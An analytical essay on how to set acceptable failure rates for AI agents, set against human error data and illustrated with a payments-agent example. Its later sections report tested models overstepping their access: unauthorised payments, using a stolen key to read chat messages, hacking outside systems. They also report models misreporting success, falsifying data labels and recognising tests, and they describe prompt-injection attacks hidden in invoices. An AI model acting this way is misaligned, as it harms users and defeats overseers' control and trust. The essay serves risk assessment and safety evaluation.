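The medical approach suits agents best when the person they serve also bears the risk. Someone who lets an agent pay her bills, knowing how often it loses money, is in much the same position as the natalizumab patient, except that no doctor has checked whether the agent is right for her.

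## Human employees and the errors that employers tolerate

An AI agent usually takes over work that people did, so the most direct reference is those people's error rate. If clerks misdirect 40 payments in a million and an agent misdirects no more than that, suppliers are no worse off and the company saves on wages. If the company rejected an agent that misdirects 30 in a million because it had hoped for ten, the clerks would go on misdirecting 40.

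In *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, Mazurowski (2021) likewise argues that hospitals should expect similar things of radiologists and AI, and treat both with a healthy mistrust, because the aim is to read scans as accurately as possible. He thinks people have good reason to mistrust AI, since they don't understand how it reaches its decisions and can't predict what it will do in new situations. But people are also bad at explaining their own decisions, and their colleagues accept the explanations anyway.

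### How often people make mistakes

Engineers who study the safety of nuclear plants use human reliability analysis to estimate how often the staff will make mistakes. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated that an operator choosing from a group of controls that differ only in their labels has a 3 in 1,000 chance of picking the wrong one, with a range from 1 to 10 in 1,000. They gave the same figure for writing down a wrong item when preparing a list. Both rates are per opportunity to make the mistake, so someone who makes 300 such choices a week would get about one wrong.

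These rates depend heavily on working conditions. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator turns a control the wrong way once in 2,000 times if it works as people expect, and once in 20 if it works strongly against their expectations. Under high stress, the second figure rises to one in two. An employer using a human error rate as a standard therefore has to specify the conditions, because people could make so many errors on a badly designed form that almost any agent would look good by comparison.

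The figures are also partly guesswork. Swain and Guttmann wrote that hardly anyone had recorded error rates in nuclear plants, so they drew on weapons factories, chemical plants, laboratory experiments and expert opinion. Decades later, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra still found that many of the usual methods lacked a strong basis in data (*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*). Kelly and Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009), a training course for the US nuclear regulator, starts from round error rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, which analysts then adjust for factors such as stress and poor instructions. For comparison, nuclear operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1 percent, in simulator tests that Gore, Dukelow and colleagues examined.

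There is better data on errors in clerical work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed in the data, 0.29 percent of fields were wrong. When two people typed the same data separately and someone resolved the differences, 0.14 percent were wrong. The error rate was 6.57 percent for pulling facts out of medical records, which takes more judgement.

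A payment might have five fields, such as the supplier's name and account number. With an error rate of 0.29 percent per field, about 1.4 percent of payments would contain at least one error. The gap between the two rates can be much wider for longer forms. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* reports that an Indian tobacco survey had errors in 0.7 percent of the fields but in 24 percent of the records for individual people, each of which had about 160 fields.

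Medical diagnosis has higher error rates still. *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs* compared an orthopaedic surgeon with an AI system at finding broken wrists. On X-rays from the front, the surgeon missed 10.3 percent of the fractures and the AI missed 8.0 percent. On X-rays from the side, the surgeon did slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) cites human error rates of 3 to 6 percent for reading general X-rays and 10 to 14 percent for judging whether a knee has osteoarthritis.

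| Task | Human error rate | Exposure unit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among identical controls | 0.3% (estimate) | One choice |
| Typing in data, one person | 0.29% | One field |
| Critical task in a reactor simulator | 1.1% | One task |
| Extracting data from medical records | 6.57% | One field |
| Finding a wrist fracture on a front-view X-ray | 10.3% | One fracture |
| Judging osteoarthritis of the knee | 10–14% | One reading |

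Ten misdirected payments in a million is far lower than these rates. But most of the table counts slips, whether or not they hurt anyone, while the ten payments are losses that nobody caught in time. Many mistyped account numbers, for example, cause no loss because the bank rejects them.

Employees also steal, and a count of honest mistakes leaves out those losses. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by an international association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by staff. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. For schemes that involved tampering with cheques and other payments, the median loss was $114,000, which is more than the payments agent loses by mistake in a year. If the company's clerks committed one such fraud every five years, it would add about $23,000 a year to the $400,000 they lose through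 errors.

The examiners also estimate that organisations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year. This figure is their professional opinion, because nobody can count undetected frauds. The report doesn't relate its cases to the number of employees or transactions, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

### What happens to a mistake before it does harm

Employers can live with error rates like these because most mistakes never get past the office. Suppose the clerks at the payments company initially misdirect 400 payments in a million, and a second clerk checks every payment and catches 90 percent of the errors. The rate that reaches the outside world is the first rate multiplied by the share of errors that the check misses:

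400 per million × 0.10 = 40 per million

A third clerk who was just as good, and whose oversights were independent of the second clerk's, would reduce this to four. A single check that catches 90 percent of errors would likewise reduce a slip rate of 3 in 1,000 to 3 in 10,000.

Swain and Guttmann also estimated that a checker misses one error in ten, with a range from one in 20 to one in two. Checking is passive work, and the checker expects to find nothing wrong. Garza and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which human inspectors had error rates of 16 to 30 percent. If the second clerk missed 30 percent of the errors, 120 misdirected payments would get through instead of 40.

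A check also catches fewer errors if whatever misled the first person misleads the checker too. Kelly and Boring give formulas for this. If a checker working independently would miss an error with probability *p*, that probability rises to (1 + 19*p*)/20 when the checker depends slightly on the first person, (1 + 6*p*)/7 when the dependence is moderate, and (1 + *p*)/2 when it is high. The table applies these formulas to the 400 misdirected payments, with *p* at 10 percent.

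| Checker's dependence on the first clerk | Chance of missing the error | Misdirected payments per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40 |
| Low | 14.5% | 58 |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 91 |
| High | 55% | 220 |
| Complete | 100% | 400 |

The course materials include a case from a radiotherapy clinic in 1991. A physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and entered its data into the treatment machine. He and a doctor then checked the machine's printout against the same chart, so the two matched. They discovered the mistake only after treatment had begun, when an observer asked how long it would take and they gave different answers. Similarly, a clerk who checks a payment against a forged invoice will find that the two match.

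Employers also limit what one person can do. A clerk may be able to release $10,000 but need a manager's signature for $100,000. This limit caps the damage from each mistake, though it doesn't make mistakes rarer. Employers can also insure against theft by staff and some other losses, so that a small firm pays a yearly premium instead of risking ruin. Insurers set premiums partly from past claims, and they have far fewer past claims for AI agents.

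The threat of dismissal gives staff a reason to be careful and honest. ACFE reports that employers dismissed 68 percent of the people who committed fraud. They referred 54 percent of cases to the police or other authorities, and 72 percent of those referrals led to a conviction, so nearly four in ten of all cases ended in conviction. Colleagues also help to expose fraud. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, and over half of the tips came from other employees. If an agent replaces the whole payments department, no colleagues are left there to notice that something looks odd.

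Workplace controls often fail, however. More than half of the frauds happened because the employer lacked controls or someone overrode the existing ones. Before a company counts a second signature as a safeguard on its staff's work, it should check whether the second person reads what they sign.

### Negligence and the employer's liability

The law of negligence also allows for some mistakes. In Britain, the United States and other common-law countries, people are generally liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. For professionals, this means showing the skill of a reasonably competent member of their profession, not staying below a fixed number of errors per year. A clerk may be negligent the first time they ignore an obvious warning, but may not be if they make all the usual checks and still pay an excellent forgery.

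This makes negligence hard to turn into a failure rate. A court looks at one payment and asks what a careful clerk would have done, so two clerks who make the same number of errors can be in very different legal positions. The equivalent test for an agent would be whether a competent clerk would have made the same mistake. An agent could then match the clerks' average of 40 errors and still fail the legal test if no competent clerk would have made those errors.

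When an employee negligently causes harm in the course of the job, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and supervised that employee carefully. This rule, called vicarious liability, lets a victim claim from a company with assets instead of from an employee who may have none. It also gives the company a financial reason to invest in checks and training.

The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' mistakes may not extend to AI agents, because an agent is not an employee in law. A supplier with an unpaid invoice can still demand the money under its contract, whoever or whatever made the mistake. But somebody without a contract, such as a person whose private records the agent published, may have to prove that the company was careless in how it chose or supervised the agent. That could be difficult if the company bought a well-regarded product and followed the instructions.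 An agent that failed as often as human clerks would then leave victims worse off, because fewer of them could recover their losses. A company that wants its agent judged by the human failure rate should accept the same responsibility for the agent as for its staff.

### Which human rate to match

The clerks in the example have an error rate of 400 in a million before the check and 40 in a million after it. If the agent replaces both the clerk and the checker, it has to match the rate of 40 in a million. If the checker stays, an agent with a rate of 400 in a million might be acceptable, provided that the checker catches its errors as often as the clerks'.

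That may not happen. Suppose the agent misdirects only 100 payments in a million, a quarter as many as the clerks did. The checker finds fewer errors than before, comes to trust the agent, and starts to catch only half of the agent's errors, the bottom of Swain and Guttmann's range. Fifty misdirected payments then get through, compared with 40 when clerks did the work.

### Whether people accept equal error rates

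In February 2022, Lenskjold and colleagues asked radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital how often radiologists and radiographers could make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and how often AI could. They became interested in this after an AI system at the hospital misclassified its first patient's knee. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3 percent from humans and 6.8 percent from AI, so they tolerated about 1.7 times as many errors from humans.

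The poll was taken quickly at a morning meeting, and the respondents included secretaries and administrators. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. They also disagreed widely about the acceptable error rate for AI, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points, larger than the average. In an earlier test the AI had an error rate of 13 percent, about twice what the staff would accept. But human readers had error rates of 10 to 14 percent on a similar task, so they would have exceeded the limit for AI too.

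The Danish team suspects that people would have reacted less strongly to a human's mistake. People forgive colleagues whom they know and like, especially when the work is new. This explains well why the limits for humans and AI differ, but it hardly justifies the difference, since the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way.

A larger Swedish survey found a bigger gap. In 2025, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed questionnaires to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults for *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026). Of these, 45 percent of the physicians and 31 percent of the other adults responded. Respondents read how well humans performed each of three medical tasks, then stated how many cases an AI could acceptably miss or refer needlessly.

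In the first task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need to be referred. The nurse refers 84 of every 100 patients with real emergencies. Physicians wanted an AI to refer at least 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need it, and both groups wanted the AI to reduce this to 50. The table shows what these answers would mean for 1,000 patients if 100 of them had real emergencies.

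| | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 16 | 594 |
| AI at the physicians' limit | 5 | 450 |
| AI at the public's limit | 0 | 450 |
| AI that refers everyone | 0 | 900 |

The physicians' answer implies a safety multiplier of 3.2 for missed emergencies and only 1.3 for needless referrals. The first is somewhat less than the four to five that people in China and South Korea wanted for deaths from self-driving cars. The public's demand for no missed emergencies can't be expressed as a multiplier, and no test could show that an AI meets it. Even if an AI caught 3,000 emergencies in a row, that would show only that it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000.

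The other two tasks were assessing sore throats and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Both groups again wanted the AI to be more accurate than people.

An AI can avoid missing any emergencies by referring everyone, as the table's last row suggests. Arvidsson makes this point in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* and adds that such a system would be useless. Similarly, a payments agent could avoid paying strangers by sending every invoice to a clerk. Limiting one kind of error therefore requires limiting the opposite kind, or at least setting a minimum amount of work the agent has to complete.

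Some professionals hold AI to a stricter standard than the average physician did. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3 percent said that an AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard that nearly all dermatologists would fail to meet.

But the preference for human readers can shrink when people have to weigh it against other things. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked patients to rank ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment, which varied in their error rate, in whether a human or an AI made the decision, and in whether anyone checked it. Patients cared most about the error rate and about having a check. They cared little whether a human or an AI made the decision, and almost not at all whether the checker was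 human. The Dutch experiment on self-driving cars also forced people to make trade-offs, and it too found a smaller demand for extra safety.

The Swedish and Danish answers may therefore overstate how much accuracy people would insist on if they had to give something up for it. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* itself acknowledges that an AI doesn't have to outperform humans to be useful, because even modest accuracy can reduce workloads and give more people access to care. A patient who would otherwise wait three months for a radiologist might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate AI reading today.

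### Rare and costly mistakes

In her 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance argues that an average error rate can make people look less reliable than they are when it matters most. This is her explanation for why self-driving cars had progressed more slowly than AI systems that process language or generate images: researchers judged AI models by average performance, while driving requires a machine to match humans at avoiding the worst outcomes.

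Vance estimates that an American driver makes about 100 decisions per mile. At one death per 100 million miles, about one decision in ten billion is fatal. One of the more reliable language systems of the time, built by the research group Redwood Research, failed about three times in 100,000. Vance also considers McDonald's, which serves 70 million people a day. She found about one news story a year of an employee shouting racial slurs at a customer, and assumed that only a tenth of such incidents make the news. That is ten incidents a year in roughly 25 billion customer visits, or one in 2.5 billion. When she worked on AI for the company's drive-throughs, the language model was not allowed to write its own replies.

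Vance presents these as rough estimates, and they depend heavily on the exposure unit. Readers who commented on the essay objected that few of a driver's decisions can be fatal, because the driver can correct most bad ones a moment later. If only one decision per mile mattered, the rate would be one in 100 million. Much of the reliability that Vance attributes to people also comes from the systems around them. Other commenters pointed out that engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars so that mistakes do less harm, and that surgery was much deadlier before surgeons improved their tools and procedures.

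Driving is no longer a good example of her point either, since Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But her distinction still matters for other kinds of work, and it explains how people can choose the wrong switch three times in 1,000 yet rarely cause a disaster. They notice most of their slips and slow down when something looks dangerous.

Suppose the clerks' 40 misdirected payments are each for $10,000, a total of $400,000 a year. The agent misdirects nine payments of $10,000 and one of $5 million, because it handles a request to send $5 million to a new account like any other invoice. Most clerks would have telephoned the supplier before sending that much. The agent makes a quarter as many errors as the clerks but loses more than 12 times as much money. A limit on the number of errors would favour the agent, so the company also needs a limit for large payments,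 or a rule that sends them to a manager.

Testing can easily miss this difference. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chatbot insults fewer than one customer in 2.5 billion, McDonald's would need 7.5 billion conversations without an insult. McDonald's serves that many customers in about 107 days, so the test is feasible there, but not at a company with a million payments a year.

### Many copies of one worker

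The clerks in a payments department differ in their training, habits and attention, so they tend to make different mistakes on different days. Copies of an AI agent run the same model, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. This correlation is the main reason to doubt that equal average error rates mean equal risk.

Suppose 1,000 companies each use a copy of the agent, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a given week. The expected number of incidents is ten a week, whether or not the copies fail together. What changes is how much the number varies. If *n* copies each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance in the number of failures is:

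*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3, so nearly every week would have between 4 and 16 incidents. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. Many weeks might then have no incidents, and an occasional week might have a hundred or more. Banks could probably investigate 16 incidents in a week and recover some of the money, but a hundred might overwhelm them.

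People's mistakes are correlated too. A confusing form will mislead many clerks, and Swain and Guttmann quote a warning that operators in a control room can unintentionally reinforce one another's wrong impressions. But a faulty update could make an agent start misreading the same field at 1,000 companies on the same morning, and it is hard to imagine every clerk at those companies doing so.

The agent's speed makes the problem worse. The company's million payments a year come to about 4,000 each working day, enough work for 28 clerks. Suppose that misunderstanding a new form sends one payment in 100 to the wrong account. A clerk who misunderstands the form will misdirect one or two payments a day, and a colleague may notice the mistake by the end of the week, whereas the agent will misdirect 40 a day. The company can limit the damage by making the agent stop after a few payments to unfamiliar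 accounts until a person has checked them.

An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so the threat of dismissal won't make it more careful. The company can instead put pressure on the provider by making it pay for mistakes or by switching to a competitor. But an agent has no debts to pay off and doesn't get bored. Long service doesn't make human staff completely trustworthy, either. In ACFE's fraud cases, the median loss was $50,000 when the fraudster had worked for the employer for less than a year and $200,000 after more than ten years.

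Criminals can manipulate both clerks and agents with a convincing message, but agents have an extra weakness. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and may not reliably distinguish them. An attacker can hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details, a technique called prompt injection. A clerk would dismiss such a sentence as ridiculous, or not see it if it was in white letters on a white page. An attacker can also keep trying with an agent, whereas a clerk who kept receiving strange invoices would call the police. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of working, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed.

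An agent's skills can also be uneven in ways an employer wouldn't expect. A person who can explain a complicated contract can almost certainly copy an account number, so employers test a few skills at an interview and infer the rest. That inference is much less safe for an AI system. One reader of Vance's essay observed that jobs have developed around the mistakes people tend to make, and Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether hospitals should tolerate an AI that makes different mistakes at the same rate as humans. The answer probably depends on whether existing checks can catch the new mistakes. A checker who has learned to look for swapped digits may not think to look for a supplier that doesn't exist.

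### What an employer can do with an agent but not with a clerk

Some of the features that make copies of an agent risky also make them easier to supervise. Besides checking payments against the bank's records, the company can log every document the agent reads and every step it takes. Few employees would tolerate this monitoring, and their employer would still not know why they chose one account over another. An agent's written explanation may not reveal its real reasons either, but the company can rerun the case with one detail changed and see whether the result changes.

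A company can also test an agent on far more cases than it could give a job applicant. If the agent handles 300,000 old invoices in a trial without a serious error, the company can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious errors on invoices like those is below one in 100,000. One clerk would need more than eight years to process that many. Old invoices won't include new kinds of forgery, so the company should keep adding new attacks to the test.

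Repeated tests are more informative when the machine being tested doesn't change. Lenskjold and colleagues note that AI devices in radiology are usually locked, so they give the same result for the same X-ray every time, and they don't get tired. Many agents are less consistent because language models often choose their words partly at random, so a company would have to run each case several times.

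When one clerk learns from a mistake, other clerks may go on making it, but a provider that corrects an agent can update every copy the same day, including those at companies that never had the problem. Over several years, this could give agents a better record than any group of employees, even if the agents started with a worse one.

A correction sent to every copy at once can also spread a new fault to all of them. A provider can reduce this risk by updating one copy in 100 first and waiting to see whether errors increase. At the payments company's volume, the updated copies would handle 10,000 payments a year. At a normal rate of ten misdirected payments in a million, they would misdirect one every ten years. The trial would therefore quickly expose an update that misdirected one payment in 100, but not one that doubled the usual rate.

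## Measured failures of AI agents and the limits now proposed

Most published failure rates for AI agents come from the companies that develop the underlying models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release major models with a system card, which reports the model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives some of the most detailed recent figures. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what its developers and users want.

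### Unauthorised payments and other failures in tests

In one set of tests, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra work in realistic office applications for email, sales and project management. OpenAI deliberately included ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which requires the model to ask for the user's approval before certain actions, such as a purchase. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

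| Failure | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 4.3 percent, an agent would make 43,000 unauthorised transactions in a million payments, but few real payments are as tricky as the ones in these tests. If one payment in 10,000 were that tricky, and the agent made no unauthorised transactions on the rest, the rate would be about four in a million. If one in 100 were, it would be 430 in a million. A company that wants to use the 4.3 percent figure therefore has to find out how often its own agent handles payments like these.

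The lower rates also depend partly on the person overseeing the agent, because the policy works by making the agent ask for approval. Someone who has to approve 50 requests a day may stop reading them. The zeros for destructive actions are also rounded, so the measured rate could be as high as one in 2,000.

To estimate how GPT-6 Astra would behave in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final turn of each conversation. Another language model simulated the computer systems' responses, and an automated monitor rated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

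The monitor gave 34 tasks a rating of 3 and none a 4. That is about 630 per million tasks, roughly half the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, although with only 34 cases the true figure could be from about 430 to 880. In one case, a user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications, and the agent took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat application. Milder misbehaviour, such as overstating success, occurred in 13.62 percent of tasks. The model's failure rate is therefore about one in seven tasks if milder misbehaviour counts as failure, and about one in 1,600 if only ratings of 3 or higher count.

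These ratings do not measure actual harm, because the monitor can make mistakes and the simulations caused no real data loss. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about risks within the company, since its engineers give agents unusually broad access.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a different exposure unit, the completion, which is a single response from the model. Anthropic found certain unauthorised workarounds in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and says they were aimed at completing the user's task. An agent may need dozens of completions for one task. If a task takes 50 and each has a 0.01 percent chance of including a workaround, about 0.5 percent of tasks would include one. That would be about eight times GPT-6 Astra's 0.063 percent rate of serious flags, even though the per-completion figure is lower. The two figures also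 cover different kinds of misbehaviour, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models.

### Repeated runs and hostile text

An agent can complete the same task safely many times and then fail. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, ran GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI, the model falsified data labels in 17 runs, or 0.17 percent. A company that tried the task 100 times would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsified labels. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which suggests a rate below 1.5 in 10,000.

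Hostile text raises the failure rate much further. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, hid instructions in the material that GPT-6 Astra read while coding, using other software or operating a computer. The instructions were meant to make it steal or destroy data, or move money without authorisation. An attacker given 15 attempts had an 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27 percent chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

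A failure rate per payment is a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker decides how many attempts to make. VentureBeat reports results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1 percent still succeeded by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed on all 200 attempts.

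If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would reach 79 percent after only eight attempts and be almost certain to succeed long before the 200th. The slower rise suggests that some situations were easy to exploit, while nearly every attempt failed in others. A tester who tries many attacks in one situation may therefore learn little about the agent's other weaknesses. For the payments agent, estimating the chance that a determined criminal succeeds within a month would be more useful than estimating the share of invoices that deceive it.

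### When the result depends on the test

Small changes to a test can greatly change the measured failure rate. Britain's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, including the internet. In some runs, the model attacked outside software projects to get the answer, for instance by contributing malicious code under a false identity. OpenAI reports that the model did this in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 (0.4 percent) when they more clearly ruled it out.

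OpenAI tested its own models with a similar temptation. It chose very hard hacking problems and put a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Which model looks safer depends on the test, so a limit on unauthorised attacks would have to specify the test as well as the rate.

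The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6 percent of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks and 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples at one of the higher effort settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how well the model is aligned. When OpenAI excluded the simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra or its predecessor had mentioned being tested, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

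### Incidents outside the tests

Some agents have done real damage. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing in 2026. Hugging Face had not set the difficult hacking exercises to which OpenAI traces the incident. OpenAI later used the same kind of problem in its test with the second copy of the answer. The AI Security Institute lists other recent cases of unauthorised hacking during tests, involving Anthropic, Meta and the institute itself. Testers can look for the same behaviour again, as OpenAI did, but they may not think of a new kind of failure until it has happened.

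In September, OpenAI began a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behaviour and published six reports covering the previous six months, according to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Reports like these show what can go wrong but not how often, since six reports could mean six incidents in a thousand test runs or in a billion. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of runs and some confidence that the company had noticed every incident.

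### Poor work and harmful work

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On the remaining 58.7 percent its work fell short of the professional's, but that is not a rate of harm. If an agent designs an ugly logo, the client can reject it and hire someone else. An agent that delivers an excellent logo and also publishes the client's files would still pass, because the score depends only on the finished work.

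OpenAI's hacking test shows that an agent's rate of task failure can differ greatly from its rate of harm. By the usual measure, GPT-6 Astra failed almost every time, solving only 1.3 percent of the hard problems, but it never attacked the system it was supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol might have found more answers by breaking the rules.

### A certificate with a public failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Levy and Perl, proposes a way to turn a tolerable failure rate into a test. First, a public authority chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure, *δ*, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it, *ε*. Then a developer or independent tester estimates the failure rate under those conditions and adds a margin for chance. The system passes if the total is no higher than *δ*.

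Suppose part of the payments agent sorts invoices into those it can pay and those a clerk should see. The authority decides that the agent may pay at most one in 100 of the invoices a clerk should see. It defines the conditions as ordinary smudges, crooked scans and small changes in layout.

The authority can also divide the limit among conditions. Levy and Perl multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then add the results. If 5 percent of invoices are badly smudged and the agent gets 10 percent of those and 0.2 percent of the others wrong, the smudged invoices contribute 0.5 percentage points and the others 0.19. The total is 0.69 percent, which is within the limit. If the office scanner deteriorates and 10 percent of invoices arrive smudged, the total rises to 1.18 percent and the same software exceeds the limit.

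The tester then takes an invoice that the agent correctly sends to a clerk and makes 1,000 altered copies. For each copy, the software assigns a confidence score between 0 and 1 to the wrong answer, "pay". Suppose these scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The agent pays if the score exceeds 0.50, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, about nine copies in 100,000 would exceed that threshold, a rate the tester can estimate even if the agent pays none of the 1,000 copies.

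The tester repeats this for many randomly chosen invoices and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin for chance as √(ln(1/*α*)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of invoices and *α* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With an average failure rate of 0.4 percent and 64,000 invoices, the margin at 99 percent confidence is 0.6 percentage points. Adding the margin to the average gives 1 percent, so the agent just passes.

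This works for a limit of one in 100 but becomes impractical as the limit gets stricter. The table assumes the average failure rate is always 40 percent of the limit.

| Limit | Invoices needed at 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 64,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 64 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 6.4 billion billion |

A tester who processed a billion images a second would need about 200 years to certify the braking system in Levy and Perl's example to the aviation limit this way. This is partly because Hoeffding's inequality relies on very few assumptions about the data and requires more cases than necessary when errors are rare. By the logic of the rule of three, 460,000 invoices without an error would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below one in 100,000. Even with that formula, a tester would still need billions of cases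 for the aviation limit.

The units also differ, because aviation's limit is per hour and the test estimates failures per image. If a camera takes 30 images a second and each error counts as a separate failure, one failure in a billion hours is about one in 100 trillion images. But consecutive images are similar and a car can recover from one mistake, so the right limit per image is somewhere between one in a billion and one in 100 trillion, and the authority would have to choose it.

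Another concern is the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the average, but 1,000 copies will rarely include one more than about 3.5 away, so the test for a bell curve has no data from the range that matters most. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method loses its formal guarantee if the scores don't follow the curve, which often happens when testers add typing errors to text for a language model. In one such experiment, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but 0.17 points is 1,700 in a million, which is far too coarse for a payments agent with a limit of ten in a million.

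The certificate also leaves out some of the failures that matter most for agents. The tester starts with invoices that the software sorts correctly, so the average excludes any invoice that it gets wrong even without a smudge. The method does not cover deliberate attacks, because Levy and Perl follow aviation in treating failures as random accidents. The method also works on software that chooses among fixed answers, while an agent may take dozens of steps and go wrong at any of them.

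Still, the proposal has advantages that don't depend on this test. The developer can't choose the failure rate after seeing the results, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test without seeing the model's internals. Levy and Perl want developers to repeat it after every significant update. They also want a monitor that switches the system to a safe fallback when conditions go beyond the certified range. The payments agent, for example, could send any invoice in an unfamiliar format to a clerk.

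They suggest that a developer whose system fails a test can retrain it and try again. An authority should probably limit the number of retries, because an unsafe system with a 1 percent chance of passing each time has an 18 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

### Intolerable risks and European law

Other proposals are less specific about the number. Campos and colleagues suggest a rule that would let a developer depart from the aviation limit with a good enough argument, so someone independent would have to judge the argument. Recommendations from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025 concern intolerable risks, which are so severe that developers should not go beyond them, and are of little help in choosing between five and 50 lost payments in a million.

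The capability thresholds that most developers use don't help with this choice either. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and then released the model. The threshold determined how much protection the model needed, but it didn't set an acceptable rate for breaking into the wrong system.

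The thresholds can be vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on its models and then decides by judgement whether they have crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but he wants to know what result on a biology test would have led to a different one. Ziosi and colleagues write that organisations in other fields conventionally set their criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compare the results with them. Doing this would answer much of Mowshowitz's complaint.

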